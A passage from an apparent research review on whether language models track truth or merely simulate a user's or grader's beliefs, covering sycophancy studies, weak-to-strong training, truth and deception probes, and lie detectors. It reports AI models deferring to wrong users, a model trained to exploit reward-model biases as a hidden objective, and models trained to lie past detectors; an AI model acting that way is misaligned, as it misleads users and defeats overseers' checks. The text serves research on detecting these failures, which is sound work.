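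Some results still suggest that models treat the user's opinion differently from other people's. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured this difference on questions with no certain answer, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They asked models for a probability p when the prompt contained no opinion, a named person's opinion or the user's opinion, and compared the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In GPT-4o-mini, the named person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and replacing that person with "I" added only 0.08. The two increases together would move a probability of 50% to about 60%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the named person's opinion had almost no effect, but the user's raised the log-odds by 1.16. Treating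 an opinion as evidence could explain most of the change in GPT-4o-mini but almost none of it in Llama 3.2 1B.

Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see it and could respond, and in others that only a private grader who checked the facts would see it. The user's wrong opinion had a similar effect in both cases. To check that the models had understood, they added a separate choice whose best option depended on whether the user would see the reply. The result is evidence against the idea that models work out how to please their reader in each conversation. It doesn't rule out that training on human approval left them with a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on who is reading.

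Finally, Shapira and colleagues looked for weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies, that is, make those replies less likely:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w measures how quickly the loss changes with the weight. Of the model's billions of weights, the researchers protected those most important for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. On new questions phrased the same way, Llama gave in to the mistaken user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect.

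The removal also made the models less responsive to useful corrections. The table shows how much a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

| Claim | Llama: before | After | Qwen: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

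None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. A second search, using only claims from reliable sources, shared 39% of its weights with the first in Llama and 30% in Qwen. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy on different examples shared about 85% and 70%, and a search based on recalling facts shared about 1% with the search for sycophancy. Deferring to a user therefore uses some, but not all, of the same weights as accepting a correction.

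This is good evidence that sycophancy is part of a wider tendency to go along with claims in the prompt, but weaker evidence that the model's judgment changes. A model could repeat what a textbook says while still representing its own answer as correct, in which case override would apply to textbooks as well as users. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says. Slocum and colleagues did reverse a truth probe's readings with system prompts, but those prompts were much more persuasive than a one-line opinion.

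Another, simpler possibility is that a model might be copying a word that the prompt has made prominent, without weighing it as evidence or trying to please anyone. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the effect of naming an answer. For short factual questions, naming the answer had almost all the effect. Copying can't explain why Gemma abandoned answers after "are you sure?", since that user named no alternative.

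### Reading both beliefs on one question

None of these experiments decodes the user's belief and the model's own judgment separately on the same question. Pandey's signal comes closest, but it combines the two by tracking whether the user's claim is wrong. It gives one reading for wrong opinions and another for right ones, regardless of the user's specific answer. *The Hypocrisy Gap* has a separate reading for truth but none for what the user believes.

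Researchers could adapt Zhu and colleagues' design for Noor's pitcher by varying the user's opinion and the correct answer independently and using a probe for each. They would have to take the readings from conversations in which the model gave way, because override and updating predict different readings only in those. The probe for the user's belief would also need examples in which the user implies an opinion without stating it. Otherwise, it might succeed by finding the user's answer in the prompt. To learn which belief the model's answer depended on, researchers would also have to intervene on the activations, as Steele and colleagues did to find the routers for Anna's cup.

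## Models trained on a flawed grader's judgments

Unlike a mistaken user, a grader usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model can copy the grader's mistakes only if it learns from labels or rewards which cases the grader gets wrong. Few experiments have examined this. In the best known, a small language model graded the answers that a larger one learned from.

### Learning from a weaker model

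Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which made it a useful but fallible supervisor. The supervisor labelled new questions, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose members differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well the student could have done. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the copy's that the student closed. Mallen and colleagues made a similar calculation for quirky models, using a probe's score in place of the student's accuracy.

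If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly, as a human simulator does, would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were far larger than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the tasks tested, this one most resembles how developers train assistants.

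Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

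Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models. They warn that human mistakes may be different, because models learn from human text and will probably become very good at predicting what people think and say. The trend towards less copying may therefore not hold when the grader is a person.

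### When mistakes are easy to copy

To test an extreme version of this worry, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The student could then imitate the supervisor by reading one word. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, so the student was almost exactly as accurate as its supervisor. The prompts resemble those that stated Alice's opinion, and here too the model may have been repeating a word without representing anyone's belief.

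Burns and colleagues also varied which questions had wrong labels while keeping the number of wrong labels the same. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned the errors faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the wrong labels were random, students often kept improving throughout training. A student's chance of doing better than its grader therefore depends on both how many mistakes the grader makes and how predictable they are. This is discouraging for the vault example, because a grader who trusts the camera will make the same mistake whenever someone tampers with the camera.

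One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied the supervisor less. The remedy helped much less when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt, where it recovered only 4.6% of the gap on average.

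Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's performance that depend mainly on the supervisor and on what the training optimises. To do well, the student needs a supervisor that is accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

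### What training on wrong labels left in the activations

Burns and colleagues also probed the student's last layer on a subset of the language tasks. A linear probe trained with correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model. After they fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's flawed labels, a new probe trained the same way was 78% accurate. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, and closed 60% of the gap between probing the original model and fine-tuning it on correct labels.

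The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. A model trained only on a flawed grader's labels can evidently contain information about the correct answers that it doesn't use in its output. But the probe was trained on correct labels for the same task, so it may have worked out the right answer by combining useful information in the student, rather than detecting a judgment the student had already made.

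The result is also weak evidence about the questions the supervisor got wrong, because the 78% accuracy is an average over all questions. Most of the supervisor's labels were correct, so training on them would strengthen features that help with the task. The researchers didn't train a second probe to predict the supervisor's answer, so it is unclear whether the student represented that answer separately or only learned a slightly distorted version of the task.

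The share of correct labels probably matters. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on data with more wrong answers, a general truth probe separated right from wrong answers less well. The comparison with Burns and colleagues isn't exact, because they trained a new probe for each task.

### A model that had read about its grader's biases

In these experiments, a student could learn about its supervisor only from the labels, but real models may also read about their graders. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward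 models would score highly, rather than just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered its objective. Their methods included behavioural attacks, searches of its training data and sparse autoencoders, which revealed features related to reward models and their biases.

The audited model's behavior is closer to human simulation than the weak-to-strong results are, because the model acts on knowledge of what its grader prefers and applies it to new cases. The features are evidence that it represents those preferences, but they don't show whether it also represents its own view of a reply's quality, which the audit wasn't designed to measure. To test that, researchers would need to measure how the model represents quality on replies where quality and the grader's preferences differ, such as a recipe that chocolate would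 spoil.

### What a model assumes about its user

Models also infer things about their users, and their behaviour can depend on who those users are. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models reported less confidence about their own behaviour, or were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, when they inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher.

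In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) tried to read such inferences from the activations. They trained decoders for two Llama 3.1 models. A decoder is a copy of the language model that takes in activations and answers, in words, questions about them such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

To make training data, the researchers wrote system prompts that revealed something about a user, such as exercising a few times a month. The user then asked a question whose answer should depend on that information, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept the cases where the model's reply showed it had used the information. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it had no direct access to the system prompt.

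Choi and colleagues distinguish a user's actual characteristics from the model's "revealed belief", which is what its replies imply about the user. To find out which gender a model assumes, for instance, they asked it to write the user's biography. On real conversations, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. The decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender.

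This distinction would matter for a grader too, because a probe trained with graders' actual beliefs as labels could miss what the model represents them as believing. The model's behaviour might provide better labels, but only when it depends on the grader's belief.

The researchers also used the decoders to adjust the activations until the decoder gave a different answer about the user. With a decoder that read and wrote all layers, this often changed the model's later behaviour. A decoder that read only a middle layer identified the user's characteristics about as well, but adjusting the activations through it had much less effect on the model. In a separate test, the researchers strengthened 14 neurons associated with France. The model became more likely to treat the user as French, and both kinds of decoder detected the change, although neither had been trained on such interventions.

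### A user representation that can be rewritten

A later method makes it part of the training that the representation must influence the model. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used two frozen copies of a language model. The first copy reads a conversation. The second sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, plus a short list of numbers extracted from the first copy's activations:

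v = A · h
new activations = h′ + B · v

Here h is the first copy's list of activations at the last token of the conversation, and h′ is the second copy's. A compresses h into a list v of 128 numbers, and B writes v into the second copy. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when its input includes the whole conversation. Since the second copy's input doesn't include the conversation, all its information about the user must come through v.

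To change what a model inferred about a user, the researchers added the average difference in v between users with one value of a characteristic and users with another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this switched 78% of the model's answers about the user to the intended value. Doing the same with the full activations switched 21%, and a random change of the same size switched 13%. The advantage over the full activations was smaller in two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points. The changes weren't very selective, because in Llama they also altered the model's answers about other characteristics 37% of the time on average. Changing the user's inferred intent also affected whether a model refused the same request.

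Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on messages in which users state their characteristics outright. These probes scored at least 0.98 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the target was what the model had inferred. A probe for a grader's belief could fail in the same way if researchers trained it on prompts that state the belief and then applied it to a model that had learned the belief from labels.

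Most of these readings are about who the user is, such as someone who lives in France, rather than what the user believes, such as wrongly thinking the diamond is safe. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a post on a research blog, comes closer to measuring beliefs. It reports that in multi-turn conversations, probes could separately read what the user believed and what was actually true. The probe for the user's belief was 81.7% accurate, but tests of whether the model used that information were inconclusive.

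### Correcting for the grader's mistaken beliefs

If developers knew what a grader believed an AI system had done, they could learn from the grader's mistaken ratings too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that people graded from video. The hand was sometimes only in front of a ball, but the graders thought it was holding the ball and approved. Their approval shows that they value grasping, so a developer who knew what they believed could count the rating as approval of grasping instead of what the hand actually did.

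Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, each with a weight for how much the grader values it:

actual value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …
grader's rating = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

For each feature, λ is how strongly it is present, ε is how strongly the grader believes it is present, and R is its weight. R is the same in both lines, so the rating differs from the actual value only because of what the grader believes.

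One of their examples is a coding assistant whose grader misses a security vulnerability. Suppose, in a simplified version, that working code is worth 3 to the grader and a vulnerability −5. The grader sees two programs that both work and both contain a vulnerability:

| Program | What the grader believes | Rating | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works and is safe | 3 | −2 |
| B | It works but is vulnerable | −2 | −2 |

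A developer can't tell from program A alone how the grader feels about vulnerabilities, because any weight would fit the rating, including a positive one that rewards unsafe code. Program B makes it possible to calculate the weight. If working code is worth 3 and B is rated −2, a vulnerability must be worth −5. Program A is therefore really worth −2, although the grader rated it 3. A reward model that didn't account for the grader's beliefs would have to fit conflicting ratings for two programs with the same features.

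The same reasoning works in general if you can produce every combination of features that could really occur by adding and subtracting the combinations the grader believes are present across all the examples. The grader can therefore misjudge many examples, but must sometimes notice each kind of flaw that matters. If no grader ever recognises a kind of tampering, the ratings contain no information about how bad it is.

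### Using activations as the grader's beliefs

Nobody has a complete list of the features a grader cares about, so Lang and Forré propose using a language model's activations instead. This requires two sets of activations, one representing what the model understands about some behaviour and one representing what the grader would understand. Developers would train a linear probe on the second set to predict the grader's ratings, then apply it to the first set to estimate the behaviour's actual value.

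Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get the second set. If the grader is mistaken only because some information is hidden, developers could give the model only what the grader saw. They could also start the prompt with "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or use a version of the model from partway through training, which might have blind spots similar to a person's. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it.

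The method works only if the same linear translation turns one set of activations into the features that are really present and the other into the features the grader believes are present. If the grader misses a vulnerability, the second set should translate into features that don't include it. The role-play experiments give some reason to doubt that a prompt would achieve this, since telling Llama to be Darwin didn't make a probe rate Darwin's false beliefs as true. A model told to think like a grader might still represent the vulnerability, and the reward probe would then learn that vulnerable code gets good ratings.

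A prompt that describes a world where the false claim is true, like those of Slocum and colleagues, might work better, but developers could write one only if they already knew what the grader wrongly believed. The proposal would work best if models stored both kinds of belief in a shared format, like the value slot for the colour of Anna's cup. If models store the grader's belief in a separate direction, that belief would be easier to compare with the truth, but developers couldn't simply use a single probe for both.

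### Telling a model how good its evaluator is

Another approach keeps the flawed ratings but tells the model how they were produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. When the model is in use, the prompt instead describes a better evaluator than any described in training. If the model has learned to adapt its answers to the description, it should behave as that evaluator would want.

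In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative point of view. The label named the point of view, and the test used a new label, "UNBIASED". In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility s, which determined the basic reward:

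| User's answer | Model calls it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | s |
| Right | Correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | Incorrect | 0 |

During training, the evaluators' suggestibility, s, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The test used a label for an evaluator with s = 0, who can't be fooled. For comparison, the researchers trained models without labels and models with shuffled labels that no longer matched the evaluators.

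| Model | Even-handedness on politics | False-positive rate on addition | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

A false positive here means accepting a user's wrong answer. Correct labels helped in both experiments and shuffled ones didn't, so the improvement came from the labels' content rather than from the extra words in the prompt. The addition results varied a lot between training runs. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to them, while in the other three it continued to agree with users.

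The addition experiment is easier than the problem a flawed human grader poses. When s is below 1, correcting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it, so part of the training already rewarded honesty, much as Alice's half did for the quirky models. The model only had to extend this pattern to a lower value of s. A model trained without labels couldn't tell when honesty earned more reward. If the values of s were spread evenly, accepting a wrong answer earned it 1 on average, the same as correcting it.

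The political experiment is a better test of whether a model can go beyond its evaluators, because none of its training texts were meant to be even-handed. But the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, so the label may have helped the trained models recover behaviour they had before training. Another Claude model scored the replies, and a closely related one had written the training texts. This could have influenced the scores, so Harris and colleagues treat the size of the effect as uncertain.

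They motivated the method with the distinction between direct translators and human simulators, but they measured only what their models said, not their activations. A model that accepts 3 + 4 = 8 for a suggestible evaluator and rejects it for a strict one might represent the answer as wrong both times. Alternatively, it might check the sum only when the label gives it a reason to.

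## What a truth probe may be reading instead of the model's judgment

A high score on a truth probe shows that the model's activations contain something that correlates with truth across the test statements. This may be the model's own judgment, but other properties can divide the statements the same way. The table lists four such properties, each with a statement where the property doesn't match truth.

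| What the probe may detect | Example | Likely reading | In fact | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people believe | "Humans have only five senses" | True | False | Common misconceptions |
| How likely the words are as text | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | False | True | Truths that people seldom write |
| How well the statement fits its context | "Paris is the capital of Italy", in a story where it has become the capital | True | False | The same statement in different contexts |
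| What the model is about to say | "12 × 12 = 244", with Bob's name in the prompt | True | False | Prompts that make the model answer falsely |

A version of the sentence about the senses comes from a dataset for training truth probes, where it is apparently labelled true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that it isn't clearly true. (People also sense balance and temperature, for example.) Few experiments control for popular belief directly. The unsupervised methods that Farquhar and colleagues tried did badly on TruthfulQA's misconceptions with a plain prompt, as they would if they were detecting popular belief. Probes trained with labels may have the same problem. Even before the model was given a role, the probe in the role-play experiments scored superseded theories as less false than average falsehoods, perhaps because respectable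 people once believed them, or because the model was less sure that they were false.

Negated statements partly control for how likely the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" may well be a likely next word because the two names so often occur together, even though it makes the sentence false. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about several subjects. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate on a subject left out of training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Training on the same facts without negation, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

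The linear probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted did handle negation from the middle layers onwards. Levinstein and Herrmann used more complex probes and read only late layers, which may explain some of the difference. Their result still shows that a probe can work across many subjects without detecting truth.

As a more direct control, Marks and Tegmark learned a direction from merely probable text, and it also shifted the model's verdicts. Measuring how much of this is due to likelihood would require statements that are likely but false or unlikely but true.

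Context can change a truth probe's readings, as the prompts describing altered worlds showed. A model's activations also carry a signal of whether a statement is coherent. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a probe on middle layers could tell coherent statements from incoherent ones such as paradoxes. Classifiers given only a statement's length or wording scored between 0.49 and 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5. The study was small and didn't test truth probes, so it shows only that there is a coherence signal they could pick up.

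The best-developed control is for the answer the model is about to give. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, where letters are assigned at random, a last-layer probe on one version of Mistral-7B read the letter the rules called for with an AUROC of 0.975. Another probe read the true bit perfectly, so the activations held both. But the published results don't separate the answer the rules prescribe from the answer the model gives. These differ only when the model breaks the rules, and Jayabahu doesn't report how the probes trained on ally trials compare with the model's answers in those cases. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) claims more broadly that probes and steering vectors relate to the answers a model would give rather than to concepts.

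### Labels have the same ambiguity as the model

Popular belief is harder to rule out than negation, because a probe is trained to predict labels that people wrote. Apart from slips, those labels record what the labeller believed, which is true only where the labeller was right. Suppose someone labels 1,000 statements and gets 20 wrong. A probe that detected the truth would disagree with 20 labels, while one that detected the labeller's belief would disagree with none, so training would favour the one that detected belief. If the labeller made no mistakes, both probes would fit the labels equally well.

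Like the reporter in the vault, a probe may either translate or simulate. Researchers who use a probe to find out which of the two a model learned therefore also have to find out which one the probe is doing.

Developers can avoid wrong labels by using only settled facts, but this also removes the cases that could distinguish truth from human belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples of statements that such a dataset has to leave out include "France is hexagonal" and claims about how the minimum wage affects unemployment. Developers most need a probe for questions they can't settle, which they also can't label. Levinstein and Herrmann list "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X" among the properties that a probe trained on the remaining statements could pick up instead of truth.

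A probe that matches a chemist's labels on statements a lay grader gets wrong can't be detecting the lay grader's beliefs, though it could be detecting what chemists believe. Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest using chances as labels, for example by describing an urn with six yellow and four purple balls and labelling "The ball drawn is purple" 0.4. This would test whether a probe registers uncertainty, but it wouldn't separate truth from human belief, because most people can work out the answer. Calculations or measurements whose results people predict badly would separate the two better.

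### Why consistency is weak evidence

Probes trained for consistency, without labels, can also learn something other than the model's judgment. Levinstein and Herrmann trained contrast-consistent search on simple facts and their negations. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%, barely above the method's minimum. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for negated ones. It had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation, although normalising the two groups should have hidden that difference.

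Tests with more logic would expose that mistake, but not every rival to truth. Consider three properties a probe might detect, with 1 for a sentence that has the property and 0 for one that doesn't:

| Property | "Humans have only five senses" | "Humans have more than five senses" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

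Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a consistency test could mistake either "true and commonly believed" or "commonly believed" for truth. For "true and commonly believed", their proof compares the property with its logical opposite, "false or not commonly believed". A probe that looked for "true and commonly believed" in both a statement and its negation would fail the test on misconceptions, because a misconception is false and its negation is not commonly believed. "Commonly believed" is the greater danger because it could pass even stricter tests, as could a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems about the loss itself give even less reason to expect a probe to find truth.

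### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a later paper by the same two philosophers, proposes four standards for counting a representation as a belief. A representation can meet them to varying degrees. The paper doesn't discuss graders, but the last column applies its standards to a representation of what a grader believes.

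| Standard | What it requires | Would the grader's belief meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Yes, on questions the grader gets right |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and don't change with rewording | Yes, if the grader is consistent |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works across subjects | Yes, if the model represents the grader's views on all of them |
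| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Yes, in a human simulator |

Herrmann and Levinstein compare testing for accuracy to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. You would start with talk about chairs in the room rather than monetary policy, because you need cases where you can assume the speaker is right. Once the method works on these cases, researchers could extend it to false beliefs. This extension is the difficult part for a grader's beliefs, because the grader also gets the obvious cases right.

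To meet the coherence standard, a method that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined with "and", in either order. Uniformity is partly a convenience. If the model represented truth along one direction for statements about cities and the opposite direction for statements about numbers, it might still track truth, but nobody could read its judgment on a new subject without knowing which direction applied.

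To illustrate the use standard, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy walk. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommended a newspaper, this would be evidence that it relied on the representation. Such a test needs more than questions that ask directly for a verdict, because a human simulator answers those according to the grader's belief. On those questions, the grader's belief would meet the standard better than the model's own judgment. In the vault example, a better test would be to have the system predict what the camera will show after someone repairs it. Only a representation of the theft should make the system predict an empty pedestal.

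*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four standards with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, but this is an easier test than learning a direction on one subject and applying it to another.

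*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to recognize correct answers on one task fail to transfer to others. Deception probes can also fail to transfer. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, the probes averaged AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on other datasets.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

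The four standards concern what a model believes at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable its beliefs should be over a conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats changes in belief during a conversation as a practical obstacle. As with mistaken users, a model that contradicts what it said under a neutral prompt may have changed its belief, so it may not be deceiving anyone.

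Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini kept this identity when a user told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, and reverted only when given strong evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, the same request was enough to make it revert. The researchers conclude that the plain statement had changed the model's belief. But a request to stop role-playing naturally cancels an instruction to pretend, and doesn't obviously apply to a plain statement of identity, so obedience could explain both results. The researchers compared only the model's replies, not its activations.

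Role-play causes a different labelling problem. One prompt from MASK, an honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would probably write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. If the model takes the scene for fiction, its reply isn't an attempt to deceive anyone, and a probe trained on such replies as examples of deception might learn to detect fiction instead.

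Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about models trained to give wrong answers after a trigger. Such a model may represent its answer as wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Bob's name could have either effect in a quirky model, and we couldn't tell which from the model's answers alone.

### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

Smith and colleagues use a pragmatic definition of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. To make such predictions, we also need some idea of what the system wants. A dog that believes there is food on the table will probably go to it, because dogs want food, but nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any. In ordinary conversation, its words are its only actions, so we can't check what it says against what it does.

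Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this kind of prediction works. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or a player in a game is secretly the werewolf. For each case, they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, decisions and bets. They then looked for a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that would predict all the answers. For a decision, the formula was:

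log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

Here p is the chance that the model acts as if the fact holds. The constants α and β describe how the model responds to one type of question, and β must be positive so that a stronger belief makes acting more likely. For instance, a bet that wins two points if the fact holds and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when z is above 1/3.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from answers to some of the questions and predicted the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions also changed more with the framing of the question. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

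This is good evidence that capable models behave coherently, but a human simulator could also behave coherently. If it always answered and bet as its grader would, a single degree of belief would predict its behaviour very well, but that degree of belief would be the grader's. Wilder notes in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* that any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and preferences, if the combination is allowed to be strange enough. Here it need not be strange, because the model might believe one thing and prefer to say another.

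Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, then collected several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probe applied before the reasoning starts may therefore miss much of the judgment the model goes on to form.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Assertion and Belief* that a model can respond sensibly to talk of belief, apparently without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. They tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but asserting the first implies that the speaker believes it. The models generally judged such sentences odd, but accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Acceptance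 rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence.

The models therefore distinguish saying a sentence from vouching for it. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker in a given situation would say and, separately, which situations the speaker of a given sentence might be in. In one situation, a speaker had evidence for a claim but still believed the opposite. Most models predicted that she would deny the claim and wouldn't say the paradoxical sentence. Yet when given that sentence, they counted her as a possible speaker. In the Qwen models and Claude Haiku, more than 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

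### When a reading is useful anyway

Developers can use a probe without first settling whether models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing beliefs to models in a sense that is defined by function and doesn't require everything human belief has. A probe may catch a grader's mistakes even if the model lacks beliefs in this sense, as long as the probe's errors differ from the grader's.

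Suppose a grader is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and two probes are each right on 80%. The first makes errors unrelated to the grader's. The second detects the grader's belief but misreads it at random on 12.5% of questions.

| | Unrelated errors | Misread grader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Disagrees with the grader | 26% of questions | 12.5% of questions |
| Grader is wrong when they disagree | 31% of the time | 10% of the time |
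| Share of the grader's mistakes caught | 80% | 12.5% |

A developer who rechecked the questions on which the first probe and the grader disagreed would find three times as many mistakes per question as by checking at random. Using the second probe this way would work no better than checking at random, although overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two probes. The first probe is useful even though it is less accurate than the grader and may not detect anything that should be called belief.

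Real human and model errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Training can also make detectors much less reliable. *Did You Lie* tested four lie detectors and found that more capable models were easier to catch when a prompt told them to lie. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. The paper concludes that such detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying but may still be useful alongside other tools. The result for trained models is more relevant to a human simulator, because its false answers come from training and not from an instruction.

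## Testing a trained model for human simulation

A human simulator would have learned its grader's mistakes from labels or ratings, and nothing in the prompt would show which answers follow a mistaken view. The table compares this situation with those researchers have studied. "Disputed" questions are those where the second belief differs from the truth.

| Experiment | Whose belief may differ from the truth? | Did training include correct answers to disputed questions? | Does a cue show which answer is wanted? | Is there causal evidence? | Was any question beyond human checking? |
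|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor's pitcher (Zhu and colleagues) | A story character's | No extra training | Yes, the question | Yes, from steering | No |
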